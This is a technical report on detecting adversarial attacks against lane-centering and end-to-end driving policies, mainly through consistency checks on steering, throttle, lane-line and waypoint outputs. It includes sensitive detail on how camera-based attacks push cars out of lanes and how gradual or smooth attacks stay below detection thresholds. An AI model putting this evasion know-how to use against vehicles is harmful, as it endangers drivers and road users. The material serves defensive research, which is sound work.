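# Action-Consistency Checks for Lane-Keeping and End-to-End Driving Policies

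## How a camera image becomes a steering or throttle command

An action-consistency check is a test that flags a driving policy's output when that output is implausible given the policy's earlier outputs or the physics of the car. A driving policy is software that turns sensor readings into driving decisions. Its output can be a steering angle, a throttle setting, a pair of lane lines with a path between them, or a plan for the next few seconds of driving. The neural networks in these policies sometimes make large errors, and an attacker can cause errors by changing what the camera records. The check needs only the policy's outputs and some knowledge of how cars move, so it can flag an error without explaining why the network made it.

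The most familiar such policy is automated lane centering (ALC), a driver-assistance function that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Tesla, GM, Honda, Toyota and Volvo all sell cars with it. ALC is Level 2 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, meaning the car steers while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Much of the security research on ALC uses openpilot, because researchers can read and modify its code. Openpilot is an open-source system from comma.ai that runs on a dashcam-like device and steers ordinary production cars.

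### One frame through openpilot v0.7.0

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen et al., 2020) documented openpilot 0.7.0, which comma.ai released in December 2019. A year later, *WIP* (Liang, Jiao et al.) traced openpilot's lane centering module by module. Together they give a fairly complete account of how openpilot processes a camera frame.

The network receives a 512 by 256 pixel image from the front camera, along with 512 numbers it saved while processing the previous frame. It outputs three curves: the left lane line, the right lane line, and a predicted path, its direct estimate of where the car should go. Each curve has 192 points at 1 m intervals ahead of the car, with an uncertainty for every point and one confidence score for the whole curve, for a total of 1,155 numbers per frame. The software then fits a third-degree polynomial to each curve. This process runs 20 times a second, so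 at 65 mph (29 m/s) the car travels about 1.5 m between frames.

A planning step merges the three curves into one desired path. Leaving out some detail, the rule is a weighted average:

d(x) = w · c(x) + (1 − w) · p(x)

Here x is the distance ahead, c is the centre between the two detected lane lines, p is the predicted path, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the network's confidence in the lines. The desired path therefore stays close to the lane centre when the markings are crisp, and closer to the predicted path when confidence is low.

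The desired path goes to a controller that uses model predictive control (MPC). Given the car's current speed and steering angle, the controller repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to find the steering that would best follow the path without breaking certain constraints. In openpilot, the constraints cover a simplified model of the car's motion, its heading and the maximum steering angle. The result is the desired steering, which is what the model and controller output before any limit applies. The controller runs at 20 Hz, like the network, and starts each search from its previous solution.

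Actuation runs at 100 Hz, so there are five control steps for every camera frame. At each step, the software moves the steering angle towards the desired value, subject to a rate limit (a cap on the change per step, 0.25° in the cars that Sato and colleagues studied), and sends the command over the car's internal network. The car carries out this command, called the actuated steering. When the desired steering jumps, the actuated steering follows only gradually, so the two signals can differ considerably during an attack, and a check on one can raise an alarm when a check on the other does not.

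Almost every stage also carries over something from the previous moment. The network keeps its 512 saved numbers, the controller keeps its last solution, and the actuator keeps its last angle. In normal driving this makes the outputs change smoothly, which is why comparing them with earlier outputs is a sensible test.

Throttle commands are produced in a similar way. In the simulations by Liang and colleagues, a simple feedback controller set the throttle to hold a reference speed. Adaptive cruise control also maintains a distance from the vehicle ahead, which openpilot estimates from the camera image using a network. A wrong distance estimate therefore affects the throttle and brakes much as a bent lane line affects the steering.

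### What has changed in current versions

openpilot no longer works quite like this. In its *Releases* notes, comma.ai lists direct output of curvature for steering as a feature of version 0.9.6, and past curvature as an extra input in version 0.9.7. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius of a path: zero on a straight, 0.002 per metre on a bend of 500 m radius. Earlier models predicted a path, which an MPC controller made feasible for the car. In *openpilot 0.10* comma.ai describes removing that controller, first from steering and later from the training process as well.

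comma.ai's 2026 release, described in *openpilot 0.11*, takes this change further. A small network with two seconds of context outputs the driving action, which it learned to do inside a simulator that is itself a neural network. A separate network still produces lane lines and road edges, but only for visualisation. Its estimate of the car ahead is the only output still used for driving, as a fallback. The most recent version, 0.11.2, dates from October 2026.

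In v0.7.0, a check on the lane lines monitored something that was used to steer the car. In version 0.11 the lines are only displayed, so an attack could change the curvature output while they stayed straight. Measurements from 2020 and 2021 therefore remain good evidence about systems that detect lanes first and plan afterwards, but for newer systems they are evidence about the physics and the limits, and much less about the network.

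### End-to-end policies

An end-to-end policy is a neural network that maps sensor input directly to a driving command or a planned path. Some research models output only a steering angle for each image, while others also output throttle and brake. A third type outputs waypoints, positions the car should reach at set times, which a conventional controller converts into steering and throttle.

End-to-end driving policies are already on the road. Tesla describes the new version of its driver-assistance software as an upgrade of "every part of the end-to-end driving network", though a driver still has to supervise it (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). In 2026, NVIDIA published Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters that takes video from up to seven cameras and outputs a future trajectory. NVIDIA evaluated it over a horizon of 6.4 seconds on 1,434 difficult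 samples, and the best of six predicted trajectories was on average 0.911 m from the reference. This average combines errors along the road with errors across it, so it is a poor measure of lane keeping, but it gives an idea of how imprecisely even a good plan predicts where a car will be.

Modular and end-to-end systems overlap. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, classify openpilot 0.9.7 as end-to-end in design, although it also predicts lane lines. For a consistency check, the practical difference is how many signals it can compare. A modular system exposes lane lines, a path and a steering angle, which should agree with each other. If a network outputs only a steering angle, the check can compare it only with the network's previous angles and the car's motion. Waypoints give the check more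 to compare, because consecutive plans cover mostly the same stretch of road.

### From wheel angle to sideways motion

Any physics-based check needs a model of how steering moves the car, usually the kinematic bicycle model. This model treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, and assumes that the tyres don't slip sideways. Sato and colleagues used it to simulate their victim car, partly because it needs only the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and the steering ratio, which converts the angle of the steering wheel into the angle of the road wheels. Both are in the car's published specifications.

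With wheelbase L, road-wheel angle δ in radians and speed v, the model gives the relations that most of the checks rest on:

- Curvature: κ = tan δ / L, which is about δ / L for the small angles of normal driving.
- Lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration of the car: a = v² · κ.
- Lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes: j = da/dt, which at constant speed is v² · dκ/dt, or about (v² / L) · dδ/dt.

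Lateral jerk at a given steering rate increases with the square of speed, so it is four times as high at 60 mph as at 30 mph. A threshold in degrees per second that suits a car park is therefore far too loose for a motorway. Thresholds in lateral acceleration and jerk avoid this problem, and they correspond more closely to what passengers feel and the grip tyres can provide.

Integrating lateral acceleration twice gives sideways displacement. If a car travels parallel to its lane and then holds a constant lateral acceleration a beyond what the road requires, it drifts by about y = ½ · a · t² after t seconds. The model becomes unreliable near the limits of grip, where tyres slip, but lane keeping rarely goes near them.

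### The attacker

Throughout this report, the attacker can alter the scene in front of the car or the image the camera captures, but not the car's software. Liang and colleagues state nearly the same assumption. Chen and colleagues examine printed patches on the road and on the back of a vehicle ahead, and cite earlier work with stickers on road signs and camera lenses. This attacker cannot switch off a check, rewrite a steering limit or falsify the car's speed sensor, but can manipulate anything that depends on the camera image, including the lane lines and any confidence scores attached to them.

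Sato and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the ALC system, since an attacker could buy or rent the same car model and reverse-engineer it, or read the code where it is public. An attacker can learn the thresholds of a check in the same way and try to stay below them. Sato and colleagues also assume that the victim's car travels at the speed limit with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead, so no other vehicle constrains its movement.

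### When an attack succeeds, and when a check does

In the road-patch literature, an attack counts as successful if it pushes the car sideways by 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road within 2.5 seconds. Sato and colleagues calculated these distances by taking standard US lane widths, 3.6 m for highways and 2.7 m for local roads, subtracting the width of a Toyota RAV4 including its mirrors (2.13 m, working back from their figures) and halving the remainder. A RAV4 that starts in the centre of its lane would touch the line after moving that far, but not cross it, and a narrower car would have to move further. In their driving-trace experiments, they measured the shift between the car's trajectories with and without the attack, so a car that was already off-centre might reach the line after a smaller or larger shift than the criterion implies.

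The 2.5-second reaction time comes from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds; Sato and colleagues chose the shortest figure to avoid overstating the attack's effectiveness. The figure is for braking, but they argue that it also applies to steering because a driver whose car is steering itself is as passive at the wheel as an ordinary driver is at the brake pedal. They also cite a simulator study of Tesla Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. Chen and colleagues also use 2.5 seconds by default and vary it in separate experiments. The figure is best treated as a convention, since an alert driver with both hands on the wheel may well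 react faster and a distracted one will react more slowly.

An attack needs little steering to meet the criterion. By the formula for sideways drift, moving a car 0.735 m in 2.5 seconds takes an extra lateral acceleration of only 0.24 m/s². An ordinary bend with a 500 m radius requires about seven times as much at 29 m/s, or about 1.7 m/s². At that speed, on a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase, the extra acceleration corresponds to turning the road wheels by about 0.04°.

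False alarm rate and detection delay describe how well a check copes with this. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no attack is under way, and papers report the rate per frame or per hour. The choice of unit can mislead. A policy running at 20 Hz produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a check that fires wrongly on one frame in a thousand would produce 72 false frames every hour. False alarms tend to occur on neighbouring frames, though, so the driver would notice fewer separate events. Detection delay is the time from when an attack first changes the policy's output to when the check raises its alarm. Lowering a threshold usually shortens the delay and raises the false alarm rate.

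The detection delay and the response together must take no longer than the attack. By the criterion above, a successful attack brings the car to the lane line in under 2.5 seconds, which is also the driver's assumed reaction time. A warning alone would therefore come too late even with no detection delay, unless the driver reacted faster than average. Against attacks this fast, an alarm is useful mainly if the car can act on it without waiting for the driver. A warning alone may be enough against slower attacks, which the criterion does not count as successes but which can still carry an inattentive driver out of the lane.

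## Flagging sudden jumps in steering, throttle and lane-line outputs

The action-consistency check that needs the least computation compares each output with the ones just before it. Cars change direction and speed gradually, so a sudden large change in a policy's output means that either the road has changed or the policy has made a mistake. The comparison takes a few arithmetic operations per frame and works on any policy that outputs numbers.

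### Change from one frame to the next

Write u(k) for the steering that the policy asks for at frame k, and Δt for the time between frames, 0.05 s at 20 Hz. The first difference is

D(k) = u(k) − u(k−1)

and the check raises an alarm when the size of D(k) exceeds a threshold. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses the average size of D(k) over a drive, under the name steering jitter, to measure how steadily an end-to-end model steers. An average over a whole drive can't flag a single frame, so a check has to test each difference as it arrives.

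Suppose the requested road-wheel angle changes by 0.1° in one frame, on a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase. At 10 m/s this is a lateral jerk of about 1.3 m/s³, which passengers would barely notice. At 29 m/s it is about 10.9 m/s³. It is better to convert the request to curvature κ and test the jerk that it would cause:

J(k) = v² · (κ(k) − κ(k−1)) / Δt

Both curvatures use the current speed v, so that braking in a bend doesn't register as a change of steering.

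Dividing by such a short time magnifies noise. If the requested lateral acceleration has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², independent between frames, the noise in J(k) has a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s³. Comparing with the output five frames back and dividing by 0.25 s reduces this to 0.28 m/s³. The longer gap makes a gradual build-up easier to detect, because the noise shrinks while the slope stays the same, but it doesn't help with a sudden step, which shrinks by the same factor as the noise.

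### Second differences

A car entering a bend needs a steady run of small steering changes, and the first difference is non-zero on every one of those frames. The second difference measures how much the change itself has changed:

D2(k) = D(k) − D(k−1) = u(k) − 2·u(k−1) + u(k−2)

The second difference is zero on a steady ramp, except at the start and end, so it can have a tight threshold even on winding roads. It also responds strongly to a single-frame spike, giving values of s, −2s and s for a spike of size s. However, it is noisier than the first difference. If each output has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the first difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ and the second √6·σ, about 1.7 times as much.

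### Comparison with a short history

Differences depend entirely on the last two or three frames, and one odd frame among them spoils the comparison. A running median is steadier:

R(k) = u(k) − median of u(k−1), …, u(k−n)

With n = 9, the reference covers the last 0.45 s, and up to four odd values in that window can't drag it outside the range of the others. R(k) is a residual, meaning the difference between an observed value and the value a reference predicts. The three tests respond quite differently to the same disturbance:

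| Disturbance in the output | First difference | Second difference | Residual against a 9-frame median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spike of size s, one frame | s, then −s | s, −2s, s | s for one frame |
| Step of size s that stays | s once | s, then −s | s for five frames |
| Ramp of s per frame | s on every frame | s once | grows to 5s and stays there |

The most important case is a step change, where an attack switches on and holds the steering at a wrong value. The difference tests can detect this for one or two frames, and the median test for a quarter of a second. After that, both tests compare new outputs against the wrong value and no longer flag it.

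The median does poorly in the last row because it lags behind any genuine ramp. A Kalman filter avoids this lag by using a motion model and an estimate of the system's state to predict the next measurement. It then corrects the estimate by part of the prediction error. For steering alone, the state can be just the angle and its rate of change.

A fuller version includes the car. The filter in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) tracks four quantities: sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it travels), yaw rate (how fast it turns), heading, and lateral offset from the lane centre. At each step it computes

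x̂(k) = A·x(k−1) + B·u(k−1)

z(k) = y(k) − C·x̂(k)

Here x(k−1) is the previous estimate of the state, u the steering command, and y the new measurement of yaw rate, heading and offset. The matrices A and B describe how the car moves, and C selects the quantities the sensors measure. The residual z shows whether the car's apparent position fits the steering it received. A standard test combines the three components of z into g = zᵀ·S⁻¹·z, where S is the covariance of z in normal operation. If the noise is Gaussian, as the paper assumes, a threshold of 16.3 on g gives a false alarm on about one frame in a thousand.

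The residual test catches a lane position that jumps sideways while the yaw sensor measures a straight course. The paper also points out that the controller steers by the filter's estimate, so any bias the filter accepts into the lateral offset displaces the car. The test limits how fast an attacker can push the estimate, but not how far. Tests that add up small residuals over time address that gap.

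### Throttle and braking

The same formulas apply to speed control once throttle and brake share one scale, for instance p(k) = throttle(k) − brake(k), which runs from −1 to 1. Switching from throttle to brake then produces a single change in p. Requested acceleration is a better signal where the system exposes it, because the same pedal position gives different accelerations in different gears and on different slopes. The check then uses longitudinal jerk, the change in requested acceleration divided by Δt.

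Braking can't have the same threshold as steering, though. When a pedestrian steps out, the right response is about the largest jump a policy ever makes, perhaps from 0 to −8 m/s² in one frame, a requested jerk of 160 m/s³. Delaying this request by 0.1 s to gather evidence would lengthen the stop by 2.9 m at 29 m/s. No comparable emergency calls for a sudden increase in throttle, so it makes sense to set a tight threshold for throttle increases and a loose one for braking.

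If a system estimates the distance h to the car ahead, that estimate can also be checked for jumps. With a closing speed c, h(k) should be near h(k−1) − c·Δt. Even at a closing speed of 30 m/s, the gap shrinks by only 1.5 m per frame. If the estimate jumps from 40 m to 80 m, the network has lost the car ahead or switched to another one. A vehicle cutting in causes a real, sudden drop in h.

Some evidence suggests that speed control deserves as much attention as steering. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at 20 Hz. When they blurred every fourth camera frame, the driving score of one policy, Transfuser, fell from 100 to 18. Its average distance from the lane centre was 0.13 m, against 0.23 m without the attack, so a check on lane position alone would have had little to detect. Transfuser completed the whole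 route, so the lost points came from infractions, which include collisions and running red lights or stop signs. The paper doesn't report throttle and brake signals frame by frame, so it is unclear whether they jumped.

### Lane-line geometry

Where a policy steers by lane lines, the lines themselves allow more specific tests. Take x as the distance ahead and y as the distance to the left, and write the fitted left line as l(x) = l0 + l1·x + l2·x² + l3·x³, and the right line r(x) likewise. Four quantities follow:

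- Width is l(x) − r(x). On standard US lanes it should be between about 2.7 and 3.6 m and roughly constant along the visible stretch.
- Lateral offset is −(l0 + r0)/2, positive when the car is left of centre. A car at 29 m/s that points 1° away from the lane direction moves sideways by 2.5 cm per frame. A 10 cm change in one frame would take an angle of about 4°.
- Heading relative to the lane is −(l1 + r1)/2, in radians for small angles. Between frames it should change by the car's own turn minus the turn of the road.
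- Curvature near the car is about l2 + r2. A reported value of 0.02 per metre at 29 m/s would require 17 m/s² of lateral acceleration, well beyond the roughly 10 m/s² that ordinary tyres manage on dry asphalt.

The width test is the easiest to explain, but it is also among the easiest to pass by accident, because two lane lines that bend together stay the same distance apart.

A stronger test uses the fact that the road stays put. In one frame the car moves forward by v·Δt and turns by ω·Δt, where ω is the yaw rate. The previous frame's line therefore predicts the current one:

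l̂(x) = l_prev(x + v·Δt) − ω·Δt·x

The check then averages the gap between l(x) and l̂(x) over the stretch that both frames cover. The prediction l̂(x) is a small-angle approximation that neglects the car's sideways movement within the frame. On a bend with a 500 m radius at 29 m/s, the forward shift alone would put the predicted line 15 cm out of place 50 m ahead, and the turning term cancels almost all of this error. The yaw sensor has to be accurate, because an error of 0.1° per frame moves the predicted line by 9 cm at that distance. Both v and ω come from the car's own sensors, which an attacker who controls only the scene can't change.

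The shift test catches lines that flicker or jump between frames, but a false line that appears fixed to the road passes because it moves through the image as a real one would. Geometry also can't show whether there is any paint under a line. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) addresses this with a small separate network that verifies the detected lines and works with any lane detector. It focuses on attacks that leave the system with "a false sense of normalcy", where the lane detector reports clean, confident lines in the wrong place.

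In openpilot 0.11, where the lines are only a display, the tests would have to run on the curvature output.

### Setting a threshold from normal driving

The usual method is to record hours of ordinary driving, compute the test quantity on every frame, and set the threshold at a high percentile. If 0.1% of normal frames exceed it, the false alarm rate is 0.1% per frame on similar roads. The percentile should come from the data rather than from a bell curve. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) uses 33,608 driving images in which the scaled steering angle has a standard deviation of 0.27 and a minimum of −2.05, more than seven standard deviations from the mean. Under a bell curve, a value that extreme would be very unlikely to appear in a dataset of that size. Steering changes probably have similar tails, since most driving is nearly straight, with occasional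 sharp turns.

A published detector shows how low the rate has to be. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tested a detector called feature squeezing. It runs the steering model on the original image and on a simplified copy with fewer colours or some smoothing, and raises an alarm if the two angles differ by more than a threshold. At their preferred threshold it detected 78% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. In a car running at 20 Hz, with its 72,000 frames an hour, this gives:

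72,000 × 0.05 = 3,600 false frames per hour

Deng and colleagues' preferred setting raises one false alarm per second. Even if these came in runs of ten neighbouring frames, the driver would still get 360 separate alarms an hour, which makes the setting unusable, at least as a warning. A tighter threshold caught nearly every attack but flagged 40% of clean frames, or 28,800 an hour, and they rejected it as unrealistic. Limiting false alarms to one per hour would require a per-frame rate of about 0.0014%.

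Requiring alarms on several consecutive frames reduces false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a three-frame rule, 9 an hour would remain if false alarms were independent. They aren't, so the true number lies between 9 and 3,600 and has to be measured from a recording. The rule delays a genuine alarm by two frames, or 0.1 s.

Flagging a jump only if it persists for several steps probably misses few attacks that matter. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in language before acting, and counted an attack as successful only if the car deviated by more than 0.5 m for k consecutive steps. Raising k from 1 to 5 barely changed the success rate, so the deviations tended to persist. However, this measured the car's motion, which a single jump in an output can affect for many steps.

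Showing that the false-alarm rate is low also takes a lot of driving. Three hours without a false alarm are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below one per hour. Claiming a rate below one per hundred hours at the same confidence takes 300 hours without a false alarm.

No amount of tuning lets a jerk test catch an attack that builds up gradually enough without also flagging bends. A car that enters a bend of 500 m radius at 29 m/s over two seconds has a lateral jerk of about 0.85 m/s³, so the threshold has to be higher than that. If an attack that just meets the highway criterion switches on in one frame, its extra 0.24 m/s² of lateral acceleration produces a jerk of 4.8 m/s³, which the test can catch. If the same attack builds up evenly over the first second, it needs 0.36 m/s², but its jerk is only 0.36 m/s³, less than half that of the bend.

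### Ordinary causes of real jumps

Lane changes are the most frequent cause of sudden jumps in lane-line outputs. When the car crosses its left marking, that line becomes its new right line, and the measured lateral offset jumps by a lane width within a frame or two. If the policy or the driver has signalled the change, a check can allow for this by expecting one jump of about the right size in the right direction.

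At merges and splits the lane widens, one line may vanish, and the detector may follow the wrong branch. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) addresses this problem in a system that uses camera lane lines to check a car's position estimate. The system takes the lane width from a detailed map so it can still compute the offset when one line is missing or wrong, and it switches detection off before the car reaches a stretch with unsuitable markings. The paper notes that driver-assistance systems generally have no such map, so a lane-centering car needs another way to know that a merge is coming.

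Sharp bends, such as motorway exit ramps, require fast steering, which a jump check can wrongly flag. Thresholds in lateral jerk cause fewer of these false alarms than thresholds in degrees, because drivers slow down for sharp bends.

Worn markings cause a different problem. In a planner like that of openpilot 0.7.0, they shift the desired path from the lane centre towards the predicted path, so if the two disagree, the desired path moves although nothing on the road has. Silencing the check whenever confidence in the lines is low would let an attacker who can lower the confidence score switch the check off. Silencing it by map position avoids this weakness.

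### Why the check has to read the desired output

Suppose an attack makes the desired steering angle jump by 10° in one frame. With a rate limit of 0.25° per control step, the actuated angle can move by at most 1.25° per camera frame, so it takes 0.4 s to cover the 10° and looks like any other manoeuvre that reaches the limit. If the desired angle returns to normal after one frame, the actuated angle moves by only 1.25° before returning.

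So a difference test on the actuated signal has no good threshold. A threshold above 1.25° per frame never fires, because the limiter keeps every change within that limit. A lower threshold fires at every legitimate turn quick enough to reach the limit, and it still can't distinguish a request for 2° from a request for 10°. The angle sensor on the steering column has the same problem, and the car's inertia smooths its signal further.

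The desired output still contains everything the model output. In a modular system, it helps to check the signal even earlier, because the planner and controller each smooth out jumps in the lane lines. A sudden jump in the lines can therefore appear as only a small, gradual change in the desired steering. In an end-to-end model, the only earlier signals are the network's internal activations.

In normal driving, the gap between the desired and actuated steering angles is small and closes quickly. If it stays large for many frames, the policy is repeatedly outputting commands that the limiter restricts.

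### What attacks do to models that output a steering angle

Research models that map one image to one steering angle are the natural place to check whether attacks cause jumps. The studies below each measure how far the attacked output is from the clean output for the same frame, which is slightly different from a jump between frames.

Chernikova and colleagues took 100 images from a public Udacity dataset and searched for small changes to each image that would push the predicted steering angle away from the recorded one. The squared error rose by a factor of 2.4 for the median image, by more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and by 69 in the worst case. A factor of 20 in squared error is a factor of about 4.5 in the angle error itself. In their printed example, the angle goes from −4.25° to −2.25°. If those are steering-wheel angles, with a typical steering ratio of 15, the change adds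 about 0.7 m/s² of lateral acceleration at 29 m/s. This is three times the lateral acceleration needed for an attack on a highway, and if the change happened within one frame, the jerk would be around 14 m/s³.

The attacker in that study keeps the change to the image small to escape anomaly-detection software. The method handles each image separately, and nothing in it keeps the steering smooth over time.

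Deng and colleagues also worked on single frames from Udacity's data, testing five attacks on three models. They scaled the steering angle to run from −1 to 1 and counted an attack as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, four of the attacks succeeded on more than 90% of frames, and the fifth on 16% to 59% depending on the model. Perturbations made for one model and tried on another succeeded only about 4% of the time. A successful attack would almost certainly cause a visible jump at the first attacked frame after a clean one, because 0.3 is about three times the models' ordinary prediction error of around 0.1. The criterion also leaves out the attacks that are hardest for a jump detector to catch, since a steady shift of 0.1 counts as a failure regardless of its effect on the car after two seconds.

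Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Driving*, attacked a well-known NVIDIA model while a simulated car was driving, so changes in the car's position affected the next image. The model's outputs range from −1 to 1. They compared an image-specific perturbation, recomputed for every frame, with an image-agnostic one, which adds the same fixed perturbation to all frames. Over 800 attacks at the same strength, the average deviation was 0.478 for the image-specific attack and 0.111 for the image-agnostic one, compared with 0.002 for random noise of equal strength. The image-specific attack drove the car off the road within several seconds, while the image-agnostic one mainly made sharp corners hard to take.

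At higher strengths the image-specific attack pushed the average deviation to 1.49 and then 2.45. Many of those outputs must have been outside the range from −1 to 1, so even a plain range check would stop them. At the standard strength, the deviation of 0.478 is almost a quarter of the full range, and the jump should be obvious when the attack begins. The difference test is much less likely to catch the attack after that, because the attack always pushes the same way and consecutive outputs may differ little. The image-agnostic deviation of 0.111 is close to the ordinary error of the same type of model in the study by Deng and colleagues (on different data), and on a winding road it could well pass for normal variation.

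These three studies assume an attacker who can edit the digital image inside the car, through a hacked control unit, malware or the robot software's messages. A roadside attacker can't, and an object on the road comes into view gradually. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor and colleagues caused lane violations and crashes by changing the physical scene in CARLA, on routes where the car should turn or go straight. Whether such a scene makes the outputs jump or change gradually depends on how quickly it comes to dominate the image.

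Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, give some idea of how attacks disturb steering over time. They ran ten 13-second trials per attack, each with 5 s of normal driving followed by 8 s of attack, on a small wheeled robot whose network outputs a target point on the road. An iterative image attack produced an average steering deviation of 0.42, often with rapid oscillation. They applied it only to every third frame, so the outputs probably alternated somewhat between clean and attacked, which would trigger a difference test repeatedly. Overwriting the steering value directly produced a steady deviation of 0.72, which would trigger the test once. False lane lines from a projector, the only one of these attacks that needs no access to the software, produced a deviation of 0.27. That attack began abruptly because the projector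 switched on at a set moment. The robots moved at 1 to 2 m/s, so these results don't transfer directly to a car on a highway.

### Published tests of jump detectors

As of 2026, no published test seems to report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of a detector that flags sudden jumps in a driving policy's desired steering. In 2021, Liang and colleagues wrote in *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* that most earlier defences either hardened the neural network or looked for anomalies in its input. More recent detectors still mostly check the input.

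The detector in *AD²* is typical. It takes two successive sets of images from three cameras and classifies the current set as clean or as one of three attacks. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, but the attacks were the three it had trained on, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that attackers don't know about the detector. *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a network trained to reproduce normal road images that raises an alarm when its reproduction error exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.035.

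Monitors that compare outputs across altered copies of one image, such as feature squeezing, are more similar to difference tests. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) describes two more. One applies nine perturbations to every frame and scores how much the driving commands change. The other, MarMot, does something similar with five alterations specific to driving. These monitors test the policy's consistency at a single instant, so they could in principle flag a steady attack that a difference test no longer detects, but they have to run the network several times per frame.

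In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues test a detector on a simulated highway driver that chooses among five actions, such as "faster", "slower" and "lane left". The detector is trained only on normal driving and reads the network's internal activations at one step. Most of the eleven versions they tried separated attacked from normal steps almost perfectly at the strongest attack setting. For their crash tests, they set the threshold to allow 10% false positives. They did not test the sequence of past actions as an extra input, but suggest it for future work. It would have helped more against their attack that alternates between "lane left" and "lane right", which is obvious in a sequence, than against the one that repeats "slower" at every step, which would show a change only at the start.

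The closest thing to a working jump test monitors the car's motion. In *A Unified Anomaly Detection Methodology for Lane-Following of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network on acceleration, turn rate and heading data from normal driving, generated by Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and sampled about 85 times a second. The network flagged false GPS signals within 0.07 s because they abruptly changed the car's computed motion. For attacks on lane detection, their method checks the images instead.

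GPS attacks are also easier to detect when they are sudden. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), all three detectors detected a constant bias within 0.2 s of its onset. Against a stealthy version, the cumulative-sum detector took 0.9 s, and another repeatedly raised false alarms on ordinary GPS noise before the attack began.

Recent attacks on complete driving systems are often smooth. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack in which a vehicle displays changing patches to lead the victim's car along a route the attacker chooses. Path curvature, hard braking and steering reversals were similar to those on the same routes driven without the attack, and in several cases lower. The researchers designed the attack to avoid abrupt steering because abrupt changes are harder to induce reliably, so an attacker can have reasons to be smooth other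 than escaping a detector. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that planned paths under attack also often stayed physically smooth while leaving the lane or overshooting the exit of a turn.

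## Flagging inconsistent plans from end-to-end driving models

Models that output waypoints allow a further check, because their successive plans overlap in time. If a model plans three seconds ahead and makes a new plan every half second, successive plans overlap by 2.5 seconds. Unless something has changed on the road or in the car's instructions, the two plans should put the car in nearly the same places at the same times during the overlap, and a large disagreement is a reason to raise an alarm.

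### The plan-overlap score

Each plan gives positions relative to the car at the moment of planning, so the check first has to move the previous plan into the car's current frame. Suppose that between the two plans the car travelled dx forward and dy to the left, and turned left by an angle ψ. A waypoint (x, y) of the previous plan then becomes

x′ = (x − dx)·cos ψ + (y − dy)·sin ψ

y′ = −(x − dx)·sin ψ + (y − dy)·cos ψ

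The car's own speed and yaw sensors supply dx, dy and ψ. The score is the average distance between the two plans over the n points in time that both cover:

S(t) = (1/n) · Σ ‖P(t, τ) − P′(t−Δ, τ+Δ)‖

Here P(t, τ) is the position that the current plan gives for τ seconds from now, P′ is the previous plan after the move, and Δ is the time between plans. Adding Δ compares the two plans at the same moment. With a Δ of half a second, a point one second ahead in the previous plan is only half a second ahead when the current plan arrives.

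Take a car driving straight at 10 m/s with plans of six waypoints, half a second apart. The previous plan went straight ahead: (5, 0), (10, 0) and so on to (30, 0). The car has since moved 5 m forward without turning, so the first of these waypoints now coincides with the car and five remain to compare. The current plan bends to the left:

| Time from now | Previous plan, moved | Current plan | Distance |
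| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | (5, 0) | (5, 0.1) | 0.1 m |
| 1.0 s | (10, 0) | (10, 0.4) | 0.4 m |
| 1.5 s | (15, 0) | (15, 0.9) | 0.9 m |
| 2.0 s | (20, 0) | (20, 1.6) | 1.6 m |
| 2.5 s | (25, 0) | (25, 2.5) | 2.5 m |

The score is 5.5 / 5 = 1.1 m. If the car follows the new plan and the next plan continues along the same curve, the score returns to zero half a second later, even if the curve leads off the road.

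### Braking, and the age of the reference plan

If the new plan instead stays in the lane but brakes at 3 m/s², as for a traffic light, the car would be 1.5·τ² metres behind the old plan after τ seconds, which averages 4.1 m over the five points. Routine braking therefore scores almost four times as high as the swerve. A usable check has to split each distance into parts along and across the road, with a much tighter threshold on the sideways part.

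The sideways part of a real attack can be small. An attack that just meets the highway criterion needs 0.24 m/s² of extra lateral acceleration. If that appears in full between one plan and the next, the two plans are 0.33 m apart sideways on average. If the acceleration instead builds up evenly over the first second, it must reach 0.36 m/s² to meet the criterion. With 20 plans a second, each plan then differs from the one before by about 2.5 cm on average, assuming that every plan holds the current acceleration constant.

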